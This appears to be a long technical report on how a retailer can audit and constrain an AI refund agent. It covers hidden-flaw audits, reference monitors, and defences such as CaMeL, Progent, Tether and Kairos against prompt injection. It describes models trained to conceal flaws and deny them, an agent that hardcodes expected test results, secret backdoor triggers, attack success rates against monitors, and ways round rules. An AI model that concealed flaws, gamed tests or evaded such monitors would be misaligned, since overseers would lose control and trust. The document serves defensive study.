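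These results appear to favour O'Neil, but they don't show that an API customer is as well placed to find hidden flaws as someone with the weights. The three best tools require the user to control the exact text that reaches the model. Anyone who runs the weights has that control, but an ordinary chat endpoint adds its own formatting. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) that some vendors have also withdrawn prefilling for their newer models. A retailer's position may therefore be closer to that of the investigator who had only chat access.

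The white-box conditions also tested particular ways of reading or changing activations and didn't include the training data or further fine-tuning. An auditor with the weights could also use all the black-box tools.

Sometimes the investigator failed to make good use of the clues a tool provided. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret, showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the flaw. A more capable auditor might use such clues better, so the results may understate the value of white-box access.

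On the hardest models, which learned the behaviour from conversations and were penalised for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Repeating a failed audit may not help much either. If every run independently had the average 35.5 per cent chance of success, seven runs would find the flaw about 95 per cent of the time. But success rates varied widely. With chat alone, the investigator found an animal-welfare bias in 60 of 64 runs, but found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model with that flaw. At that lower rate, seven runs would have about a 36 per cent chance of finding it.

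Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw and the investigator is told to find it, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model that has none. A run also counts as a success if one of ten guesses is right, but an auditor of a real model would still have to work out which guess to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues add that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

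### Medical models that gave up their flaws

Two studies from November 2026 had much better results with queries. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes small neural networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk of death that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. GPT-6 Astra then examined the networks with a calculator. In some runs the calculator held the network's weights, and in others it only returned the network's predictions.

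Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one and raised no false alarms in the 21 runs on networks without one. It was as accurate in the 18 runs where it had only predictions as in those where it had the weights. Another network had learned from records that left out deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified that group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. When it had the weights but no calculator, it became unreliable once a network had around 3,500 weights. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to compute mattered for auditing these networks and access to the weights did not.

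For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), they then trained eight models on real patient records from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Each copy either underestimated the risk for some group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using queries alone. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversal. A script that Liu and Yang had written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

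Astra was much worse at recognising clean models, and reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on them. If a hospital rejected every model with a reported problem, it would reject most of the clean ones. By Bayes' rule, a report of at least one problem multiplies the odds that a model has a planted flaw by at most 1/0.875, or about 1.14.

Liu and Yang checked the reports with a program that queried the model again. Of the 1,089 reports it could check, 60 per cent failed. Most of the failures described real but small steps, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The first problem on Astra's list passed the check in at least 68 of 72 runs on flawed models and in 6 of 24 runs on clean ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model has a planted flaw by at least 3.8.

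### Why a language model is harder to audit

The stroke models took only 25 inputs, 21 of them yes-or-no. Those 21 have at most about 2 million combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. The planted flaws made the models underestimate risk for groups that made up between 6 and 13 per cent of patients, so even a random search would come across such patients quickly. The flaws were hidden from the auditor at the start, but they weren't tied to anything as rare as a three-word trigger.

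Each query also returned an exact number. In a smooth model, a small change to a patient's details usually produces a small change in the predicted risk, so an auditor can infer a pattern from scattered queries. A language model replies in text, often with some randomness, and entering a secret phrase with one word missing may give no sign that the tester is close. Liu and Yang suggest that few inputs and smooth predictions may have made the simulated networks easier to audit.

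The auditor also knew what to compare the models with. Doctors know that drowsiness after a stroke is a bad sign, so a model that predicts lower risk for drowsy patients stands out. Astra could also fit a simple model to the predictions and look for groups whose predictions departed from it. The prompt for the stroke study didn't mention planted flaws, but it named the three kinds of problem to report. Nobody had trained these models to conceal anything, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had trained theirs to do so. A prediction model also can't deny having a flaw or recognise that it is being tested.

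A refund agent falls somewhere in between. The retailer can check each decision against its written policy, and can systematically vary the product, price, delivery date and reason. This could well reveal that the agent always refuses refunds on one brand of kettle. But the order note can contain any text, and the policy doesn't list the phrases that might trigger a different decision.

### Guessing what a model trained on

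Because poisoned training data can cause a hidden flaw, an auditor may want to know whether a model trained on a particular set of documents. Most methods for detecting this use token probabilities, which many APIs restrict. Lau and colleagues developed one that needs only the model's next token:

1. They choose 100 documents from the dataset in question and 16 positions in each.
2. At each position, they ask the model to predict the next token from the preceding text.
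3. They ask again with extracts from three similar documents placed in front.
4. They count how often the extra text corrects a wrong prediction and how often it spoils a right one.

Adding similar documents as context helps a model predict unfamiliar text but tends to interfere with its predictions of memorised text. For one document in a small open model's training data, the added context corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. For a patent published after the model's training, it corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

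On 11 open models with known training data, the method had an average AUC of 0.952, meaning that a dataset the model had trained on would score higher than one it had not trained on about 95 per cent of the time. The test takes at most 3,200 requests per dataset, which an outsider can afford.

The method did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually answered as an assistant instead of continuing the document, so Lau and colleagues consider those results unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the researchers expected to be in the training data scored about the same as text from 2026. One likely reason is that capable models already predict familiar text so well that the added context changes few of their answers.

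Even a clear score would not prove that a vendor had used a dataset. It shows that added context affects the model's predictions in a way typical of memorised text, but differences in style between the older documents and the newer ones used for comparison could also affect the score. The model might also have seen the same passages quoted elsewhere. Vendors rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how often the method is wrong on commercial models. Lau and colleagues accept that black-box evidence alone can't establish whether a dataset was used.

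Proof that a poisoned page was in the training data would not show the retailer whether the model had learned the trigger, but an auditor would then know which phrase to try. Casper and colleagues list investigating data poisoning as one use of access to training data. An auditor with that access could search for suspicious documents directly.

### Flaws within and beyond the reach of queries

| Kind of flaw | Example in the refund agent | How well queries find it |
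|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that appears in many ordinary replies | It praises every customer excessively | Well, usually through chat alone |
| A consistent error in a sizeable group of cases, with a clear standard to compare against | It refuses valid claims for one brand | Well, if the tester varies the cases systematically and checks each reported error |
| A condition that belongs to a recognisable type | It approves any refund for someone who claims to work for the vendor | Unevenly; success depends on a good guess or on tools that many APIs don't offer |
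| Behaviour that the model has learned to conceal | It denies having a preference that affects its decisions | Often poorly, and worse when training penalised confessions |
| Use of particular training data | It trained on a poisoned web page | Queries can suggest it but not prove it |
| An arbitrary secret trigger | It approves any refund when a note contains three particular words | Practically never, without a clue to the words |

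In the last case, better questions may not help even in principle. Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant behaviour in some kinds of model that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. The retailer can report which conditions it tried and what the agent did under each, but it can't conclude from those results that the model has no hidden conditional behaviour.

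## How the orchestration layer enforces a rule

The fifth claim on the retailer's list is that the agent pays no refund above 200 dollars without staff approval. The retailer can guarantee this without knowing anything about the model, because the model only proposes refunds and the retailer's orchestration layer controls payment.

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole design on this separation. It adds that the separation provides security only if the software that requests actions and the software that carries them out have separate credentials and privileges. If the program that runs the agent holds the password to the payment service, and the model can run code inside that program, the model can issue refunds without passing any check.

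### An instruction, a judge or a rule in code

The simplest way to impose the limit is to write it in the system prompt. The model will probably follow it most of the time, but the retailer can only estimate how often, and customers can try to persuade the model to ignore it. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran an airline simulation in which one customer lies to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents that relied on the written policy alone handled this customer correctly in at most one of 16 attempts. When code checked the booking in the database first, they succeeded in all 16.

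The retailer could also ask a second model to judge each proposed refund. A judge can weigh context that a fixed rule ignores, but it is a language model too, and the same lies may fool it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, tested such a judge, the Auto Mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, on recorded runs of coding agents:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
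|---|---|---|
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with the full written policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |
| Tether, which applies fixed rules | 100% | 4.7% |

The judge could also give different verdicts on the same run. The comparison favours Tether, because Sistla and colleagues refined its policy on runs from these benchmarks and left out runs with actions Tether can't trace. Still, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past a judge that misses 8 per cent of attacks. If the attempts were independent, 35 would give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

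A rule in code compares the amount with 200 and gives the same answer every time, whatever the customer has written. But such a rule works only if software can decide it from the data it has. Code can check what an order cost but not whether the coffee machine really arrived broken.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers call a checkpoint of this kind a *reference monitor*. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, with three requirements:

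1. It is always invoked, so no action can go around it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it, least of all the programs it controls.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The refund agent would fail the first requirement if it had another way to give money away, such as an unchecked tool for issuing store credit or a web browser logged in to the payment service. It would fail the second if it could edit the file that contains the limit or write to the record of past refunds. Even a harmless-looking tool for adding notes to an order would make it fail the second requirement if the monitor accepted a note saying "approved by manager" as an approval.

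The third requirement rules out using another language model as the monitor. A programmer can read every line of a short function and work out what it does in each case, but nobody can do this with a model's billions of weights.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the model decides to refund the full price of the $340 coffee machine that a customer reported broken.

1. *Proposal*: The model outputs a tool call with an order number and an amount.
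2. *Parsing*: The orchestration layer converts the text into an order number and a whole number of cents. It rejects the call if a value is missing or the tool doesn't exist.
3. *Provenance*: The monitor works out where each value came from. The order number came from the customer's message, so the monitor checks that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in. The model supplied the amount, so the monitor looks up what the customer paid. The call contains no account to pay, because the software always refunds the original card.
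4. *Rule check*: The monitor applies the 200-dollar rule.
5. *Decision*: The monitor can permit the refund, deny it or hold it for a person. It holds this one, and a staff member sees the order and the amount.
6. *Execution*: Once the staff member approves, the software submits the call to the monitor again, which now permits it. The software then instructs the payment service.
7. *Log entry*: The monitor records the call, the decision, the reason and the name of the approver. It also records calls that it denied.

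The staff member should approve this exact refund, not just "the next refund". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which a user approves an agent's next email. Before the agent sends it, an instruction hidden in an incoming message makes the agent email private data. The approval covers any email, so this one uses it up, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. Approving the exact message prevents this. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, likewise ties each approval to one operation with exact inputs and lets the agent use it only once.

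### The 200-dollar rule in pseudocode

Apart from the logging, the rule takes about a dozen lines:

```
LIMIT = 20000                                # 200 dollars in cents

check_refund(customer, order_id, amount):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order is missing or order.customer != customer: return DENY
    if amount is not a whole number or amount <= 0:    return DENY

    lock(order_id):                          # one refund at a time
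        total = ledger.total(order_id) + amount
        if total > order.price_paid:         return DENY
        if total > LIMIT:
            if not approvals.use_up(order_id, amount): return HOLD
        ledger.add(order_id, amount)         # before any money moves
    return PERMIT
```

The customer's identity comes from the login session, so the model can't choose it. The function `use_up` looks for an unused staff approval for exactly this order and amount, and marks it as used.

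The running total prevents the model from splitting a large refund. If the rule applied only to single amounts, the model could refund the coffee machine in two payments of 170 dollars. With the running total, the first payment passes, but the second brings the total to 340 dollars, so the monitor holds it. Without the check for negative amounts, a "refund" of minus 200 dollars would lower the total and make room for another payment.

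Without the lock, two calls that arrive together could both read a total of zero before either added its 170 dollars, and both would pass.

The monitor also adds the amount to the total before the payment goes out, and leaves it there if the payment fails. Agenra treats its limits on use in the same way. When a payment service doesn't respond, the retailer may not know whether the money moved, and a model that tried again could pay twice. As a result, some customers whose refunds failed will have to wait for a staff member to correct the total.

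The retailer still has to decide whether its claim means a limit per order or per customer. This code adds up refunds per order, so a customer with five orders could get up to 200 dollars on each without approval. If the retailer wants a limit per customer, it has to keep the total per customer.

### Why the limit holds for every possible output

The retailer can prove that the rule works by looking at what one model output can do:

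- At the start, the total for an order is zero and no money has moved.
- If the monitor denies or holds a call, the total stays the same and no money moves.
- If the monitor permits a call, the total rises first. The new total is at most 200 dollars, or a staff member has approved this exact refund.

No payment can take an order's refunds above 200 dollars unless a staff member approved that payment, no matter how many outputs the model produces or in what order. This follows by induction, because the limit holds at the start and no single step can break it.

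The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its outputs. It holds even if a dishonest reseller has substituted a cheap model, if the model has a secret trigger or behaves well only during tests, or if a program that produces random text takes the model's place. A vendor's update can't invalidate the proof either, so the retailer needs to repeat it only when its own software changes.

Enforcement does depend on the rest of the system. The order database and the ledger must be correct, there must be no other route to the payment service, nobody must be able to forge an approval, and the payment service must pay the amount it is instructed to pay. The retailer can check most of these conditions by reading its own code and settings. Even then, the agent may cause harm without breaking a rule on actions, for example by paying 150 dollars to someone who doesn't deserve it. The second claim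 covers this case.

Some guarantees are harder to make without assumptions about the model. Dongol uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to study whether an attacker can learn a secret from an agent. His main theorem covers an agent that loses access to any tool an attacker could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted text. The theorem assumes that each malicious instruction causes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a model that looks at a secret before deciding whether to obey.

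Anyone can tell from a record of an agent's payments whether it broke the refund limit, but whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different.

### Four checks on an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues measured what happens when software checks an agent's actions against written policy. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes a database. The tools carry out any well-formed change, even one the airline's policy forbids. The policy appears only in the agent's instructions.

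The first test ran GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, on 50 tasks with five attempts each. In 78 per cent of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, so an operator reading the transcript might have thought the task had succeeded.

They then added four *gates*, which are short functions that compare a proposed change with the database before it happens. They also checked the gates' rejections, pooled over several runs, against the correct solution to each task:

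| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is not eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Charging the wrong price for bags, or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, getting 26 per cent of tasks right on all five attempts, up from 8 per cent. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once.

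The security checks helped the agent complete more tasks because a forbidden change usually ruined the task, and blocking it gave the agent another chance. Of the 31 additional successes in the first experiment, 25 came from tasks in which a gate had blocked something. Part of the gain may have come from the messages explaining each rejection, which hinted at what to do instead. But on one task, the agent kept running into the same gate despite these hints and never finished.

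The gates blocked 132 changes proposed by GPT-4o mini, in 83 of 250 attempts. GPT-5.2, a better model, still proposed forbidden changes in 43 of 250. Reddy and colleagues don't report the rate of violations before and after adding the gates. For the four rules they encoded, the rate afterwards should be zero as long as the gates work. But their software let a change through if a gate crashed, so that a bug wouldn't block legitimate changes. A retailer protecting its money should do the opposite and deny the refund when a gate crashes.

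The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so a gate can reliably enforce a badly written rule. Across all four gates, about one in five rejections blocked a change that the correct solution required. The retailer should therefore review a sample of denied refunds as well as paid ones.

A gate is also unnecessary if the tool already enforces the rule. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools reject many forbidden changes. The success rate there was 62.5 per cent without added gates and 57.8 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The retailer might do best to put its limit inside the refund tool.

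### CaMeL and the origin of data

A limit on amounts doesn't stop a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model may then do harm with tools it is allowed to use. Vendors and researchers have tried to make models ignore such instructions, but Dongol cites work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences.

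CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that the attacker may succeed in fooling a model and limits what the attacker gains. Suppose a staff member tells an office assistant: "Read the courier's email about this order and send the customer the new delivery date." As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the system, it would work like this:

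1. A *privileged model* reads only the staff member's request. It writes a plan as a short program: read the email, extract the date, look up the customer's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the courier's email and returns a date.
4. The interpreter stores the date with a label, called a *capability*, that records where the value came from and who may read it.
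5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to a stranger, the privileged model never receives it. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a wrong value and can't add a step to the plan. A wrong value could still do damage if the plan took the recipient's address from the email. CaMeL therefore also needs the labels, which let a policy require that the address come from the order database.

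This design suits the refund agent poorly because CaMeL treats the person making the request as trusted, and here the requests come from the retailer's customers, some of whom are attackers. The retailer would have to write the plan itself and treat every customer message as untrusted text. That is possible for a routine task such as a refund, but the agent would lose much of its flexibility.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks. An unprotected agent would fail some tasks too, so the protection did not cause all of the failures. But Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, think many of them arose because the policy treated all untrusted data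 as equally dangerous. They suggest relaxing the policy for read-only actions and asking for confirmation before moderately risky ones.

Running two models also takes more time and money than running one. Based on response times typical of GPT-4, Tallam and Miller estimate that a task could take more than ten seconds if the quarantined model has to read ten emails. Customers might tolerate that delay for a refund, but probably not for every reply in a conversation.

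Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. Their program translates the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, then searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can write a better plan. Checking the whole plan also allows rules about what must eventually happen, such as "every ticket the agent opens must be closed". A monitor that only permits or denies single calls can't enforce such rules, because it can't ensure that a required action happens. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops.

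Labels also have to stay with the data when one agent passes work to another. If an agent puts text from an email into a message to a second agent, the second may treat that text as an instruction from a trusted source. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an interpreter that keeps untrusted data out of such messages and passes it separately, with its labels attached.

### Progent and least privilege

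*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies *least privilege*, the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires. It represents these permissions as a list of rules about tools and their inputs. For the coffee machine, the list might permit looking up this one order and emailing this one customer. When the agent makes a call, Progent first applies any rule that forbids it, then looks for a rule that allows it, and blocks the call if it finds neither.

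Writing such a list by hand for every request would be tedious, so a language model writes it from the user's request and updates it as the agent gathers more information. Because an injected instruction could cause the model to add a permission, Progent uses a *solver*, a program for deciding logical questions, to compare the old and new lists. If the new list allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone must approve the change. About 6 per cent of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

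On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with an approver who accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore blocked nothing, so the figures mainly show that the language model wrote good lists. Even without updates, its first list reduced attack success to 2.5 per cent.

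With a careful approver, the retailer would have a real guarantee, but only that the agent stays within the list. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's security depends on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong. If the first list allows refunds of any size, Progent will allow them too. Progent supports fixed policies that take priority over the generated ones, so the retailer can reduce this risk by putting the 200-dollar limit in a fixed policy.

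### What machine-checked proofs add

The proof of the refund limit above is short enough to check by reading, but people easily miss a case when a monitor has many rules, labels and approvals. Agenra and Tether both have proofs written in Lean, a proof assistant.

| | Agenra | Tether |
|---|---|---|
| Agents it controls | Those that call a fixed set of tools | Those that run arbitrary commands on a computer |
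| What the proofs establish | Among other things, no permission goes over its limit on use, and inputs come from the operations the rules name | Seven properties of one policy hold for any sequence of permitted actions, such as that secret data never reaches the agent |
| What they take for granted | The code that translates policies and calls tools, the behaviour of the tools, correct labels, and one call at a time | The operating system, the tracing of commands, and the translation of traces into actions |

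Agenra's limits on use closely resemble the retailer's running total. In Agenra's main example, an agent may send one report to one person. Shivakumar and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the agent tries to send it at most once, even if that attempt fails. The report's text must come from an operation that removes private fields, and the address must match the one from a designated directory. The proofs don't establish that the operation removes every private field or that the directory is correct.

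Tether deals with a harder problem, since a command such as "run this script" reveals little about what the script will do. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network requests, and records the command's calls to the operating system. From these calls it infers a list of simple actions, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

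Tether's decisions, like those under the refund rule, depend on what happened earlier. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive file over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, because the report has inherited the label "sensitive" from the copied file.

Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs of the seven properties. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whether a person or a model wrote it, but people still have to check that the stated properties are the ones they want.

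The unproved parts are a bigger concern. When Sistla and colleagues set an AI agent to attack Tether, an early version let 40 per cent of the attacks through, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give a file a second name. The proofs could not have revealed this gap, because they start from the list of actions that the tracing produces. After two rounds of fixes, none of the attacks succeeded, but this test result does not prove that the tracing is complete.

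A proof also covers only one version of the rules, and retailers change their rules. Shivakumar and colleagues show that even adding a permission can have unintended effects. Suppose a policy's first permission allows one refund on order B, its second allows one refund on order A, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. If someone then widens the first permission to cover either order, a refund on order A uses it up, and a later refund on order B fails. The agent can also refund order A twice, once under each permission.

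Their software checks whether every sequence of calls that worked before a change will still work after it. They tested it on 51 changes they wrote, and it approved all 21 that kept everything working and none of the other 30. But a change that passes this check can still be unsafe. In their example, raising the number of permitted reports from one to two breaks nothing, but it allows a second report. If the retailer raised its limit from 200 to 300 dollars, every refund that went through before would still do so, but the fifth claim would be false.

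## What enforced rules leave unchecked

No output of the refund agent's model can break the 200-dollar limit, provided that:

- *Coverage*: every way of giving a customer money passes through the monitor.
- *Correct rule*: the code forbids what the retailer meant to forbid.
- *Accurate data*: the prices, order records and labels that the monitor reads are right.
- *Protection*: neither the agent nor a customer can alter the monitor or the records it relies on.

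None of these premises concerns the model, but each of them can fail.

A rule can easily miss some of the ways to do what it forbids. Schneider (2000) warned in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a rule against sending messages works only if its designer has found every way to send one, including ways deep in the system. If the retailer's agent can't refund a $340 coffee machine, it may still be able to ship a free replacement or give away discount codes or loyalty points. An agent that can write and run its own programs has many more ways around a rule. In 2026, agents under test acted outside environments that their developers had believed were sealed.

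A data error can be as ordinary as an order database that stores the list price and ignores a 50-dollar voucher. The monitor will then permit a refund of 50 dollars more than the customer paid.

### Rules that no halting monitor can enforce

Even when all four premises hold, a monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule. Schneider studied monitors that watch a single run of a program, step by step, and halt it when the next step would break the rule. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "this never happens". Such a rule meets three conditions:

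1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The refund limit meets all three. The record of one run shows whether a payment went over the limit without approval, a later event can't undo the violation, and the violation happens at a particular payment.

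The rule "every valid claim eventually leads to a refund" fails the third condition. A customer who has waited six months might still get the money tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish a violation from the record. The monitor could block all the agent's other actions until it pays, but the agent could then do nothing.

A deadline only partly changes this. If every valid claim must lead to a refund within 14 days, a monitor can detect a violation on day 15, so the rule is a safety property. The monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory to cover such cases by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In practice, the retailer needs software that acts itself, for example by passing every claim to a staff member after 12 days.

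Rules about secrets fail the first condition. For example, the retailer might keep a private fraud flag on some customers that the agent must not reveal. A flagged customer asks about a refund, and the agent says it will take five working days. That reply is harmless if the agent gives everyone the same answer, but it reveals the flag if other customers hear "two days". A monitor that sees only this conversation can't distinguish these two cases.

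The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send anything after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the fraud file, and block its messages from then on. But this also blocks harmless replies. A monitor that blocks everything satisfies every safety property, so the retailer also has to measure how many valid claims its agent settles.

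### Choosing which rules to put in code

In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose four questions for deciding where a rule belongs. Can software observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for software to apply? Is there time to intervene without defeating the task? Could someone determine afterwards from the records whether the rule was followed?

If the first three answers are yes, software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. If not, but the records are good enough, an auditor can check it later. Applied to the refund agent, the test gives roughly these results:

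| Rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above 200 dollars without approval | Code that runs before the payment | The amount is visible, the rule is clear, and the payment can wait |
| The agent states the return deadline correctly | Later audits of conversations | The record contains every statement, but software can't reliably judge every phrasing |
| Exceptions for customers in hardship are fair | A person's judgment | People disagree about what is fair |
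| The vendor doesn't train on customers' messages | The choice of vendor and the contract | The retailer can't observe or reconstruct what happens on the vendor's servers |

Koch and Wellbrock derived the test from 24 sources and illustrated it with an invented purchasing agent. They did not evaluate it in an experiment, but it is a useful way to avoid writing code for a rule that code can't decide.

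### A permitted refund to the wrong customer

Ana returns a 150-dollar kettle, and the warehouse mistakenly scans it against Ben's order. Ben still has his kettle, but he sees "returned" on his account and asks for a refund. The order is his, the amount matches what he paid, and it is below the limit, so the monitor permits the refund.

A monitor can catch some of these errors by checking whether a request is plausible. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, built such a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. An agent may have permission to order a repair, and may take its data from an approved source, yet order the repair for a healthy machine. ConfGuard makes two checks:

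- It compares each prediction of a machine's remaining life with earlier predictions for the same machine. Remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one operating cycle per cycle.
- It works out how urgent the maintenance is by a fixed rule, and rejects the agent's decision if the two differ.

Arunkumar and colleagues ran tests on simulated jet-engine data, with a small open-weight model as the agent. A monitor that checked only permissions and the origin of data was no better against the main attacks than a careful prompt. Instructions hidden in manuals changed the urgency the agent assigned 29 per cent of the time, and tampered sensor readings led to harmful decisions 54 per cent of the time. ConfGuard reduced the first figure to zero by design, because it rejects every decision that differs from its own rule. It reduced the second to 12 per cent, and sent 8 per cent of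 normal decisions to a person.

The retailer can also check physical facts, such as where the courier collected the parcel and how much it weighs. The monitor could hold Ben's refund because the kettle came from Ana's address.

Such checks protect only the fields for which independent evidence exists. When attackers changed the part number, technician or time slot instead of the urgency, they succeeded 16 per cent of the time with ConfGuard and 18 per cent without it. Adding the check on where data came from stopped these attacks, so the two kinds of check work best together.

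An attacker can also gradually shift the baseline that a rule relies on. ConfGuard compares each prediction with recent ones that it accepted, so someone who controls the sensors can move the baseline by changing the readings slightly each time. In a worst-case test, this caused false alarms on 64 per cent of readings from healthy machines. Comparing predictions with the last inspection instead, with inspections every 25 cycles, reduced that to 48 per cent. A retailer that checks refunds against a customer's history has the same weakness, because the customer can claim slightly more each month. In both cases the code is protected, but the attacker can influence the records it uses.

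### Actions that cannot be undone

The retailer can't recall an email and may struggle to recover a refund, but the evidence that an action was a mistake sometimes appears only a few steps later. A monitor that must permit or deny each action immediately will sometimes have to do so before that evidence is available.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a monitor that can also postpone the decision. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with controlled connections to the outside. Kairos sits at that boundary, so it catches the effects of a script the agent wrote as well as those of an ordinary tool call. It treats a doubtful action in one of three ways:

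- If the agent changes a file, it continues with a private copy, and the original stays as it was.
- If the agent sends a request and doesn't need the answer, Kairos holds the request and returns a stand-in reply.
- If the agent needs the real answer, Kairos must decide at once.

In one example, a coding agent follows a web guide's instructions to install a small script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. Such scripts are common, so Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. The script then runs and tries to send out a private key. Kairos's fixed rules block the request, and a reviewer (a person or another language model) discards the script. Because Kairos can hold an action and carry it out later, it can enforce more kinds of rule than the monitors in Schneider's proof.

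On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A stricter version that refused every doubtful action stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 85.1 per cent. These tests used simulated tools instead of the virtual machine, so they provide evidence about Kairos's decisions but not about whether an agent could escape it.

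The retailer could hold payments and emails until a conversation ends. If a customer reports one broken kettle and then nine more, a staff member can review all ten claims together. But someone still has to decide, and may decide wrongly. When attackers adapted their instructions to Kairos, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, typically on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. Holding actions also disrupts later steps. On open-ended tasks, agents kept 90 per cent of their usefulness after one held action, but only 62 per cent after two or more.

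### What the agent tells customers and the vendor

An agent can do harm without calling a tool. If it tells a customer she has 90 days to return a coffee machine when the policy allows 30, she may lose her money. Hempel and colleagues' guarantees exclude harm caused by reply text.

The retailer can reduce the risk by having its own software write the sentences that matter most. The agent would choose a template, and the software would fill in the deadline or amount from the database. A second model could compare the rest of each reply with the written policy. It would miss some errors, so the retailer would still need to sample conversations to estimate how often false statements get through.

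Customer data can leave the retailer even before the model proposes a tool call, because every request to the model sends the conversation to the vendor. A check on tool calls comes too late to stop this. Kairos records this traffic but doesn't block it, on the assumption that the vendor isn't helping the attacker. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the need for that assumption, but customers can't do this with a closed-weight model.

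The retailer can replace names and addresses with placeholders before sending a request, then restore them in the reply. It can also ask the vendor to keep less data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers an option to keep no data. Google's standard period is 90 days. But placeholder software will miss some details that customers type in their own words, and the retailer can't see whether the vendor deletes data.

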